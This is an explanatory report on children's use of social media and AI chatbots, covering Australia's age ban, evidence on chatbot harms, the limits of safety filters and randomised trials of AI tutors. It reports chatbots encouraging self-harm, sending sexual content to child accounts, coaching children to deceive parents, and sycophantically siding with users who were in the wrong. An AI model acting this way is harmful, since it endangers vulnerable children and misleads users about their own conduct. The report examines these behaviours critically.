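Half of the children who still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. The evaluation found no change in sleep, self-esteem, distress or well-being, and almost no change in what children did offline. They did more homework, but the first survey ran into the summer holidays.

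This tells us very little about whether social media is harmful. Even if giving up an account improved a child's well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect, the average would rise by about 0.03, because only about one child in ten gave one up. A survey of 803 children is too small to detect that. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* treats better mental health as the result that ultimately matters, since such laws are based on Haidt's claim about it, but the law has not yet tested that claim.

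An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), was no more conclusive. It followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should differ little except in whether the law applies to them. The comparison of daily use rested on 49 adolescents just under 16 and 38 just over, and its margin of error, from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83, ruled out almost nothing. In the whole sample, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. That would fit a modest effect of the law, but the older group had only 100 members and teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older.

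Haidt presumably hopes that children who leave social media go outside. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 25–39% of teenagers, depending on age group, thought they were spending more time on outdoor play and recreation, and only 4–9% thought they were spending less. But these figures are the teenagers' own impressions, and they include those over 16, whom the law doesn't affect. The official evaluation asked how often children played sport or saw friends in person, and found no change. Not many teenagers moved to AI companions either, since more said they had cut down on them than said they used them more.

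Some children did go elsewhere online. Use of Reddit, which the law covers, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, and use of Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Children also used messaging and games more often. Researchers tracked where these children went, which nobody did for bored children when playgrounds became safer. They found a small shift but did not show that the new places were worse. The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because a child hiding an account may be slower to ask for help. A less troubling explanation, also given in the evaluation, is that publicity before the law may have made parents unusually attentive for a while.

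Later evidence suggests that compliance has weakened. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban four months after it began, and about 5% two months later. Teenagers said they would obey only if two-thirds of their peers did, and they saw those who obeyed as less popular.

Opting out is harder online than on the playground. A child who refuses to climb to the high branch can still play with friends on the grass, but a teenager who leaves the app where everyone else talks may be left out of the conversation. This gives Haidt a good argument for a common rule, since a single family can't solve the problem alone. But a badly enforced rule may mainly isolate the children who obey it.

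### What moved online and what nobody tested

The distinction between encountering a danger and being harmed by it has remained well supported. So has the observation that restriction has drawbacks, although researchers have described these more often than they have measured them. Even the Australian law reflects some weighing of benefits, since it exempts messaging services and lets children watch videos without an account.

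Two other parts of the playground argument have never been applied to children's lives online. A parks department can decide how many broken arms are acceptable on a swing, because it can count them. Nobody has proposed a comparable figure for social media, such as how many teenagers may lose sleep or become self-critical because of a feature before its owner must change it, and the surveys couldn't provide that count. The owner's interests also differ, because many platforms earn more the longer a child keeps scrolling, while a council earns nothing when a child stays on the swing until dark. The fourth C in CO:RE's classification, "contract", covers dangers that come from a child's commercial relationship with a company.

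The other missing part is learning. If Australia manages to enforce its law, large numbers of teenagers would open their first accounts at 16, which could incidentally test whether earlier practice online helps. If the resilience researchers are right, these newcomers should be worse at handling abuse, scams and pressure than earlier 16-year-olds who had years of practice, whereas Haidt's view implies they should do at least as well because they had more time to grow up first. The official evaluation will run until late 2027, but about 5% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban by mid-2026, so there may be too few newcomers to compare.

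## What psychological harm do AI systems do, and how well can it be observed?

In tests, chatbots have encouraged self-harm and produced sexual content on accounts meant for children, and families have sued over several deaths. Nobody knows how often such conversations lead to harm. The evidence on slower harms, such as dependence and withdrawal from other people, is weaker, and the main randomised trial studied only adults. Some people also worry that AI changes how children learn to trust and understand people, but so far researchers have measured children's choices and beliefs rather than harm.

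Many children could be affected. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator, reports that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both turn to them for companionship. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September 2026, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by the Irish online-safety organisation Children of the Digital Age. Of those who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. About 53% of these users had used one for schoolwork, and 9% had used one for company or someone to talk to. That 9% would be roughly 7% of all children online. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* instead gives the 81% for ages 11 to 17, and adds that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily.

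The 9% may understate how many children treat a chatbot as a companion. In an earlier British report, Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), 35% of children who had used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, and 12% said they talked to one because they had nobody else. Many of these children were probably using a general assistant. *Talking to machines* (2026), from the Australian regulator eSafety, notes that assistants such as ChatGPT and companions such as Character.AI increasingly share features like memory and a human-like manner, so a study of companion apps alone would miss much of the companionship children find in chatbots.

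None of these figures measures harm. Researchers have made several lists of possible harms. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, 2026), a framework for doctors, parents and policymakers, lists data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviews 100 studies of young people and AI using YAIR, a taxonomy of 84 risks in six categories. Such lists help researchers decide where to look, but a risk can be listed without anyone having measured it. Sorting the harms by how quickly they would show is more useful for judging how well they could be observed.

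| Kind of harm | Examples | When it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Acute | Encouragement of self-harm, sexual messages | During a conversation or soon after |
| Gradual | Dependence on a chatbot, withdrawal from people | Over weeks or months |
| Developmental | Misplaced trust, a distorted understanding of other people | Over years |

### Acute harm

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not rule on whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Saha and colleagues recount that in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts and given him information related to self-harm. OpenAI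 denies responsibility and has argued in court that the boy was at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help.

These cases contain unusually good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, because the families recovered long records of the conversations. Both sides can describe a record accurately, since a chatbot may recommend a helpline many times and still write something dangerous on another night. But the record can't show whether the child would have died anyway. Lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because families can sue only if they find the conversations, and conversations in which a chatbot helped, such as by persuading a teenager to call a friend, don't lead to lawsuits.

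Tests give a better idea of how often chatbots respond badly. Saha and colleagues cite evaluations in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use, and referred the user to support in only 10%. Radesky and colleagues cite an advocacy group's report on children's accounts on Character.AI, where chatbots gave advice on how to lie to parents and hide the smell of alcohol, and encouraged users to stop taking medication or to self-harm.

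Toys for younger children have similar faults. For its report *AI Toys*, the American non-profit Common Sense Media tested three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, on accounts set to ages 6 to 13. All three had safeguards around sensitive topics, yet 27% of their outputs were inappropriate for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play. When testers mentioned being hurt or scared, some responses suggested telling an adult, while others treated it as part of a game.

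The 27% is the fault rate in testing, and a child at home would probably see a different rate because it depends heavily on what the testers ask. A child who mostly wants jokes and lion noises will get far fewer bad answers than someone looking for them. The tests still show that the hazard exists in products on sale, just as an inspector can show that a gap is wide enough to trap a head before any child gets stuck. That is reason enough to fix a hazard that adds nothing to the toy.

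Sexual content is another case where there is little to weigh. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) found that one in ten young people in Britain reported intimate or sexual interactions with AI companions, though its survey seems to have covered young adults rather than children. Radesky and colleagues argue that sexual approaches from a chatbot could do the same damage as grooming by a person, which is associated with shame, depression and suicidal thoughts. They infer this from the harm done by human offenders, some of which comes from threats, shared pictures and the prospect of meeting. A chatbot may not reproduce that harm, but few people would want to test this by experiment.

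AI can also harm children who never use it. Saha and colleagues mention a 17-year-old in Spain whom police investigated in 2025 for allegedly using AI to make and sell fake nude images of 16 classmates. This harm is comparatively easy to observe, because there are pictures, identifiable victims and a suspect. Most of the suspected harms of talking with AI leave much less evidence.

### Gradual harm

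Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers risks beyond single harmful messages. In an example from Children of the Digital Age, a child keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Every reply may be sensible, but the child could come to rely on the chatbot instead of talking to the friends.

The best-known experiment on this kind of harm is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic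 use.

The assigned conditions made fairly small and inconsistent differences. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study.

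That last result, which news reports often give as evidence of harm, is not from the randomised part of the study. Participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Everybody in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether people with one become lonelier than people without. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time for friendships to end, and the participants were adults, whose social habits are more settled than a 13-year-old's. Radesky and colleagues expect teenagers to be more prone to compulsive use because they have weaker impulse control. That is plausible, but this trial didn't test it.

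A cohort study of teenagers gives some reason to think that mental health problems come before dependence on AI. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology Panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. The share who met the researchers' definition of AI dependence rose from 17% to 24%. Teenagers with more mental health problems in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second, but those who were dependent in the first did not go on to have more mental health problems.

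That counts against the simplest account, in which chatbots make healthy teenagers ill, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Two questionnaires can miss an effect that takes years to appear, and an average over nearly 4,000 teenagers can hide serious harm to a few. Dependence might also keep an unhappy teenager unhappy without worsening the symptoms.

Other work points to the same group of children. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, cites research in which teenagers tended to prefer a chatbot with a warmer, more personal manner, especially if they had poor relationships with family and friends or were stressed and anxious. In the survey by Internet Matters, half of vulnerable children said chatting with AI felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. (Vulnerable here means that a child has special educational needs, or a health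 condition that needs professional help.)

Chatbots could plausibly do the most good and the most harm to these children. If a girl with no one to talk to spends her evenings with a chatbot, it may be relieving her loneliness or removing her reason to look for friends, and a survey can't separate the two. Classroom studies give some sign that AI can displace conversation. In the research that Saha and colleagues reviewed, pupils who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion, and children began to ask the AI questions instead of asking classmates. But children can ask their classmates fewer questions during lessons without losing friends.

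The companies' designs are also indirect evidence. Common Sense Media found that AI toys often use a child's name, refer to earlier conversations and express concern or excitement about the child's day. Companies market some of them as constant companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child attached to the toy may be upset when the hours run out. These designs show that the makers are trying to create attachment, though only 22% of parents in the organisation's poll wanted an AI toy to be a companion. The testers did not measure whether children became attached, or what happened to them if they did.

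### Developmental harm

Children might also grow up with a different sense of whom to trust and how other people think. An experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, which Kim Astor and colleagues published in September 2026, comes closest to addressing this question. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment.

The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child first chatted with ChatGPT's voice mode for about five minutes. The child then had 21 questions to ask, and for each one had to choose between ChatGPT on an iPad and a parent waiting in another room at the end of a phone. Seven of the questions were about facts, seven about the child's own life and seven about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot without saying anything. The researchers scored the choices from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the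 AI), which converts into these averages:

| Questions put to ChatGPT, out of seven | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The researchers had expected children to prefer the AI for facts and their parents for personal questions. They had made no prediction about questions about other people, which children treated much like questions about the moon. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

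Of the children, 82% said that the AI could make mistakes, so they were not simply gullible. Among the 35 eight-year-olds, 94% said so, yet only one said that their parent knew more than the AI. The researchers suggest that if children often use AI to make sense of people, this could shape the concepts they use to think about others.

That is a reasonable worry, but the experiment did not test it. It measured which source children chose on one occasion, just after they had spent five minutes playing with ChatGPT, which was new and exciting. The children all came from one Swedish university city, and nobody asked them why they chose a source. Choosing ChatGPT is also not harmful in itself. Some of its answers about a staring classmate might have been better than a parent's, and at home a child can ask both.

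Younger children may have less idea of what they are talking to. In a 2021 study cited by Radesky and colleagues, 46% of children aged 6 to 10 believed a familiar voice assistant could think, 65% that it could be a friend and 41% that they could trust it with a secret. Those assistants were much less fluent than today's chatbots, so the figures could now be higher, but they could also be lower if children who have grown up with the technology are better informed.

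Evidence about developmental harm is missing mostly because too little time has passed. To show that AI had altered someone's understanding of people, researchers would have to follow children for years and compare those who used it heavily with similar children who used it little. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a child who started talking to it at six is at most ten now. Nobody can yet observe whether such children have trouble with friendships at 16.

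### Why ordinary observation fails

A parent beside a climbing frame sees the child slip, but a child's conversation with a chatbot usually takes place out of sight, and the child may not want anyone to read it. Even people with partial access can miss the important part. Children of the Digital Age describes a review of young people's chatbot conversations in which the researchers could read what the young people had typed but not the replies. Parents who rely on an app can have the same problem. Common Sense Media found that "real-time" warnings from AI toys arrived late and that the transcripts for parents left out words without explanation.

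There is also no equivalent of the hospital data that Ball used. Hospitals can record that a child fell from a swing, but they have no routine way to record that a chatbot was involved in a teenager's self-harm, and the doctor may never learn of it. AI companies can count worrying conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would have been more than a million people a week. This estimate is useful for judging how many people need help, but it doesn't measure how many were harmed by ChatGPT, because most of them may have been suicidal before they opened it. OpenAI also gave no separate figure for children.

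Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people who choose to use an AI system may already differ from those who don't. In an invented example, 20 of 100 children are lonely, and 40% of the lonely children and 20% of the others use a companion chatbot that has no effect on anyone. Eight of the 24 users are lonely, or a third, compared with 12 of the 76 non-users, or about a sixth. The Chinese cohort study suggests that real differences arise partly in this way.

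A trial would avoid that bias, but it takes time, and the product changes in the meantime. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. Participants in a study that month would have talked to two rather different chatbots under one name. The Uppsala researchers tested children during 2025 and published in September 2026, when the voice mode they had studied was already out of date. A swing doesn't change until somebody alters it, so what the council learns about it one summer still applies the next.

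### What safety systems look for

Companies run automatic filters over conversations, which might seem to provide the missing surveillance. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined the published definitions behind 17 safety systems, policies and tests, including several that companies use in their products. They could classify 144 categories by what each one describes:

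| What the category describes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's output | 104 | 72% |
| The user's intent | 25 | 17% |
| The user's own state, or the effect on the user | 15 | 10% |

Ten of those 15 concern harm from the AI system itself, such as emotional dependence, but all ten come from research tests and taxonomies, not from the filters companies run. Among the filters, only OpenAI's self-harm category touched on the user's own safety. A typical filter can stop a chatbot from writing something violent, but it would not flag six months of friendly messages to a child who has stopped seeing friends.

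Egal and Taskin were mainly interested in children who reveal that somebody is hurting them. In August 2026 they sent five invented messages to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In one, a child asking for help with homework mentions violence at home in passing. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question a trained interviewer would ask. All six recognised abuse when a child described it happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret, a request much closer to what filters already screen for.

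Thirty responses are too few to rank the chatbots, and the two researchers at first disagreed about how to score six of the responses. Companies may also monitor users in ways they don't publish. But the main finding is about the definitions, which anyone can read.

Watching the child's state instead would create its own problems. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a real sign of abuse, and that a filter catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about one alert in twelve would be real. Egal and Taskin point out that children often complain about their parents, that child-protection services already receive too many referrals, and that telling a parent may be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. People or software would also have to read much of what children write in private.

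According to a review by Saha and colleagues, the best moderation system in a 2025 test missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI. They also found that researchers had proposed many more safeguards than they had built, and had evaluated few of those, often by technical accuracy rather than by whether children were safer. Saha and colleagues searched mainly computing conferences, so they may have missed clinical studies.

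### How large a study would have to be

Suppose researchers follow 3,000 children who use a chatbot for a year, and none has a serious event, such as a suicide attempt that investigators attribute to the chatbot. That sounds reassuring. But if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no events would be:

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, the study rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of children.) In a country with five million child users, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 5,000 serious events a year. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the researchers would need to study about 300,000 children without seeing any events.

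Rare playground injuries raise the same statistical problem, as the Sydney trial showed, but it is easier to establish what caused a single injury. If a child falls from the council's swing and breaks an arm, the cause is obvious, and the council can inspect the chain, the slope and the landing area that afternoon. After a teenager's suicide attempt, investigators may spend months studying the teenager's messages with an AI system and still disagree about what part the messages played.

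A common condition such as depression is harder still, because individual cases give no clue to their cause. Researchers have to compare groups. Suppose that 10% of children become depressed without a chatbot and 11% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they would need:

Children per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ (0.11 − 0.10)² ≈ 14,700

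In a trial with about 15,000 children in each group, or 30,000 altogether, a rise in depression from 10% to 11% would mean about 1,500 expected cases in one group and 1,650 in the other. With only 1,000 children in each group, we would expect 100 and 110 cases, and the trial would detect the rise about one time in nine. The OpenAI-MIT trial had 981 participants in total, split between nine combinations of voice and topic.

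A rise of one percentage point would mean 10,000 more depressed children for every million users, but it could easily go unnoticed. Real trials would lose further statistical power because researchers can offer children a chatbot but can't make them use it. If only half used it, the expected difference would shrink to half a point, and each group would need about 58,000 children to detect it.

Studies can use fewer children if researchers measure symptoms on a scale instead of counting diagnoses. If a chatbot made every child very slightly more depressed, raising the share above the threshold for diagnosis from 10% to 11%, a study could detect the change with about 5,200 children per group. This method works poorly if most children are unaffected and a few are badly hurt, which is the pattern the lawsuits allege.

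The Toronto researchers who compared sand with wood fibre playground surfaces could count broken arms, and 28 schools were enough to show a large difference. A comparable study of chatbots would have to link health services' records of which children have depression with companies' records of who uses a chatbot, and nobody currently holds both. Linking the records could supply the numbers, but it would reduce children's privacy. Lonely children would also still be more likely than others to use chatbots, so a higher rate of depression among users would not by itself show that chatbots caused it.

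## Do AI systems give children useful challenge or take it away?

AI systems can do either, depending largely on how much of the thinking they leave to the child. At a Turkish high school, students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later did worse on their own than students who had practised without one. AI tutors designed to hold back answers have mostly avoided this harm, and some have raised scores. The main experiments on social challenge involved adults, who became less willing to make up after a quarrel if a chatbot took their side. These experiments don't show that an always-agreeable companion keeps children from learning to deal with people, though that is plausible.

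Lowering a climbing frame takes away some of the benefit along with the danger. But an AI maths tutor that occasionally produced violent or sexual replies wouldn't teach fractions any better. Learners need difficulty, which isn't the same as danger, and the main worry about AI in schools is that it removes the difficulty.

### Three trials in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compares two chatbots based on GPT-4, now an old model, at a high school in Turkey. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone, which Ghahramani (2026) announced for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studies Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning platform Khan Academy, in Tennessee. In all three trials, researchers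 chose at random which students would get the AI.

| | Turkey | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Nearly 1,000, grades 9–11 | 1,763, grades 7–8 | Remedial maths groups at 18 schools, grades 6–8 |
| Length | Four 90-minute sessions | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years |
| Comparison | Practice without AI | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial lessons, often with other software |
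| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations (SD) | −0.19 with plain chatbot, −0.01 with hints | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| New rank of a student at the 50th percentile | 42nd with plain chatbot, 50th with hints | 60th | 52nd or 53rd |

The Turkish figures in SD come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares several such trials. One of the Turkish chatbots, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot.

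GPT Tutor avoided almost all of this harm. Its users more than doubled their practice grades but did no better in the exam than students without AI, so they apparently learned nothing extra. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the students who used AI also overestimated how well they were learning. GPT Base was therefore a hazard in the sense used for children's play, because students couldn't perceive the harm it was doing to their learning.

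The Sierra Leone trial had the best result. In half of their maths lessons, students worked in pairs on tasks their teacher had prepared, using Gemini's Guided Learning mode on a shared device, and the teacher then led a class discussion. Of Gemini's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and only 2% contained direct solutions. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

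The trial compared this whole package with ordinary lessons, so it can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini and how much from working in pairs or from the teachers' preparation. Students who were already good at maths gained more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD.

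In Tennessee, most students largely ignored Khanmigo, an AI tutor that was one click away and gave hints, not answers. In the second year, 96% of students messaged it at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, so Khanmigo may have added very little. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

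Children climb because it's exciting, and adults often have to hold them back. Few children feel that way about equations, so many will avoid a challenge if they can. A chatbot that gives answers makes that easier, and children may not use one that only gives hints. The Sierra Leone teachers had less trouble with this because they made Gemini part of the lesson.

### Why hints and full answers may differ

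A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 without help must remember to subtract 5 from both sides, divide by 3 and check that x = 5 works. A hint such as "how could you get rid of the 5?" leaves most of these steps to the student. If the student is given a full answer, the student only has to copy it, but will need to do the steps alone in the exam.

Some indirect evidence comes from an American maths platform whose exercises included word problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which they couldn't. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the word problems than on the graph problems, and did relatively worse on word problems in supervised tests. FutureEd, an education think tank, identifies the study as *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026. Nobody recorded whether these students used ChatGPT, but it's hard to think of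 another reason why only the problems that were easy to paste would be affected.

But an explained answer can teach more than a hint. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cao and others with 199 American college students. Some immediately got the right answer and an explanation from GPT-5, while others first got encouragement and hints. The second group felt more independent and put in more mental effort, but scored lower on the test afterwards, so more effort doesn't always lead to more learning. A student who has never seen an equation can't do much with the hint about the 5, just as a toddler can't do much with a rung that is out of reach.

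The timing of the help might explain why the two studies had different results. Cao's students got feedback on work they had done, while the Turkish students could ask for a solution before trying. If timing is the reason, making students try first should help. However, Walker and colleagues report that a study of American college students found no significant benefit from this. Cao's experiment and the Turkish one also differed in the students' ages, the subject and the model, so it remains unclear whether timing explains the difference.

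Another approach is to prevent students from skipping the challenge. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested AI help in a maths programme, with and without a rule that students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The rule alone didn't improve scores on a later test. Combining the rule with AI help produced the most encouraging results, but these were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the students had practised.

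In a collection of 1,686 papers, Walker and colleagues found 52 studies that could test cause and effect. AI seemed to help more when students used it to understand something than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, and those with AI still knew more a week later than those without it. The gains lasted better among students who used AI for explanations than among those who had it draft essays. But the students chose how to use it, so this difference may arise because stronger students were more likely to ask for explanations.

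Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and few followed students for long. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports that a review found serious flaws in the more favorable summaries of the research. AI tools can still produce good results when teachers design them. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), such a tool raised scores by 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

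### Flattery and willingness to apologise

Children also need practice dealing with other people. A chatbot can interfere with this by taking a child's side in a quarrel when the child is in the wrong. This is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Reddit users can be wrong too, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so today's figures could be quite different.

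The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a franker chatbot. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings, compared with franker ones.

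| | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is still a large drop for one short conversation, if it lasts. But the researchers asked people right after the chat what they intended to do, and didn't check whether they later apologised. The participants' average age was 38. Children might be easier to sway, or parents and teachers might correct them more often.

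People trusted the sycophantic replies more and were keener to use the chatbot again. In the second experiment, telling people whether the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference, so a warning label may not help much. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests a possible mechanism: sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

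In the experiments, people advised by a frank chatbot were more willing to apologise than people advised by a sycophantic one. An AI system can therefore provide some social challenge, if its developer is willing to make it less pleasant to use. The experiments compared only these two kinds of advice, so they can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

### The friction argument

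Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote a commentary on this research, *In defense of social friction* (2026). In a passage quoted by the newsletter Relational AI, she argues that people never understand each other perfectly, and that dealing with the resulting friction deepens relationships and teaches moral understanding. Cheng told Stanford Report (2026) that AI makes it "really easy to avoid friction with other people", and that some of this friction can be productive.

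Suppose a ten-year-old tells a friend's secret, and the friend stops speaking to her. To get him back, she has to notice that he is hurt, work out why, and offer an apology he might refuse. If she confides in a companion chatbot instead, she can have a friendly conversation without doing any of this. In the playground analogy, the chatbot is an over-padded playground that keeps children from getting hurt but also from learning to climb.

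A sycophantic chatbot could be worse than padding because it can teach a child something false. It can tell the girl that she did nothing wrong, and she may then treat her next friend the same way.

An agreeable chatbot takes away useful challenge only if it replaces time with people or changes how the child treats them. A girl who chats with one for twenty minutes at bedtime still has to deal with her classmates all day. Evidence that chatbots displace children's friendships is thin, and the adult experiments don't address it because they tested bad advice about one quarrel rather than the effects of growing up with an agreeable companion.

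Some friction with other people teaches children very little. A boy whose classmates mock his stammer may learn only to keep quiet. Someone can accept that friction can help children learn without defending every unpleasant encounter.

### Practising with a chatbot

A chatbot could give the boy with the stammer practice he doesn't get elsewhere. He could rehearse asking to join a game, try several ways of saying it and take as long as he liked. A child who is stuck in hospital or whose disability makes conversation slow might benefit in the same way. Children like these may otherwise have nobody to talk to, and the friction argument is weaker when the chatbot isn't replacing a friend.

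Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Chan and others that tested something close to rehearsal. For two weeks, 134 university students either wrote a journal or discussed their social dilemmas every day with an AI companion. One version of the companion was affirming, another asked empathic questions and a third gave general support. Students who used any of the three versions became more confident in their social abilities than those who kept a journal.

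The affirming companion improved students' positive feelings the most, while the questioning one brought the broadest social and emotional gains. This is some evidence that agreement doesn't always do harm, though it also suggests that questions help more. But a student can feel confident without being good with people, and one who has only practised with a patient chatbot might be unprepared for a real flatmate who interrupts.

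In another trial that Walker and colleagues cite, American college students who used an AI well-being app for six weeks reported more resilience and social connection. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Neither trial shows what would happen to an isolated twelve-year-old, who has fewer people to learn from and may use a chatbot for years.

Children might also learn from a chatbot's mistakes. This is the closest parallel to risky play, because children would learn from the fault itself. A child who catches a chatbot inventing a battle or getting a sum wrong learns to check, much as a climber learns to test a branch. There is a little evidence that such skills help. In a study of 179 undergraduates, those who were better at prompting an AI and checking its answers learned more from it. In another study, of 42 undergraduates using AI in a course, those who had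 to answer for themselves first found the AI less credible than those who could use it freely.

These results don't show that encountering errors teaches people to catch them. A weak branch usually warns a climber by bending before it breaks, but a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. Errors also become rarer as chatbots improve, so children get less practice at spotting them. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a child who checks them all will find that 99 are correct, and will probably stop checking. A teacher could instead hand out ten answers and tell the children that two are false. They would then get the practice without relying on a chatbot that might mislead them at home.

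### Can AI's benefits be had without its risks?

In tutoring, AI systems can mostly give children useful challenge. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British secondary schools in which a human tutor checked each of the AI's messages before the student saw it. According to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, the tutors approved 76% of the messages with little or no editing. Students who got this help then succeeded on 66% of questions on later topics, compared with 61% for those taught only by humans and 56% for those who got fixed hints. The check could stop a harmful or mistaken message without making the maths any easier, but it needs a paid adult, which a child using a chatbot at home doesn't have.

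The benefits and risks of a companion chatbot are hard to separate. A lonely child may find comfort in one because it is patient, affectionate and always available, but these qualities could also make the child dependent on it. A limit of half an hour a day would reduce both the comfort and the risk of dependence. Removing sexual messages and encouragement of self-harm would make the chatbot safer without reducing the comfort.

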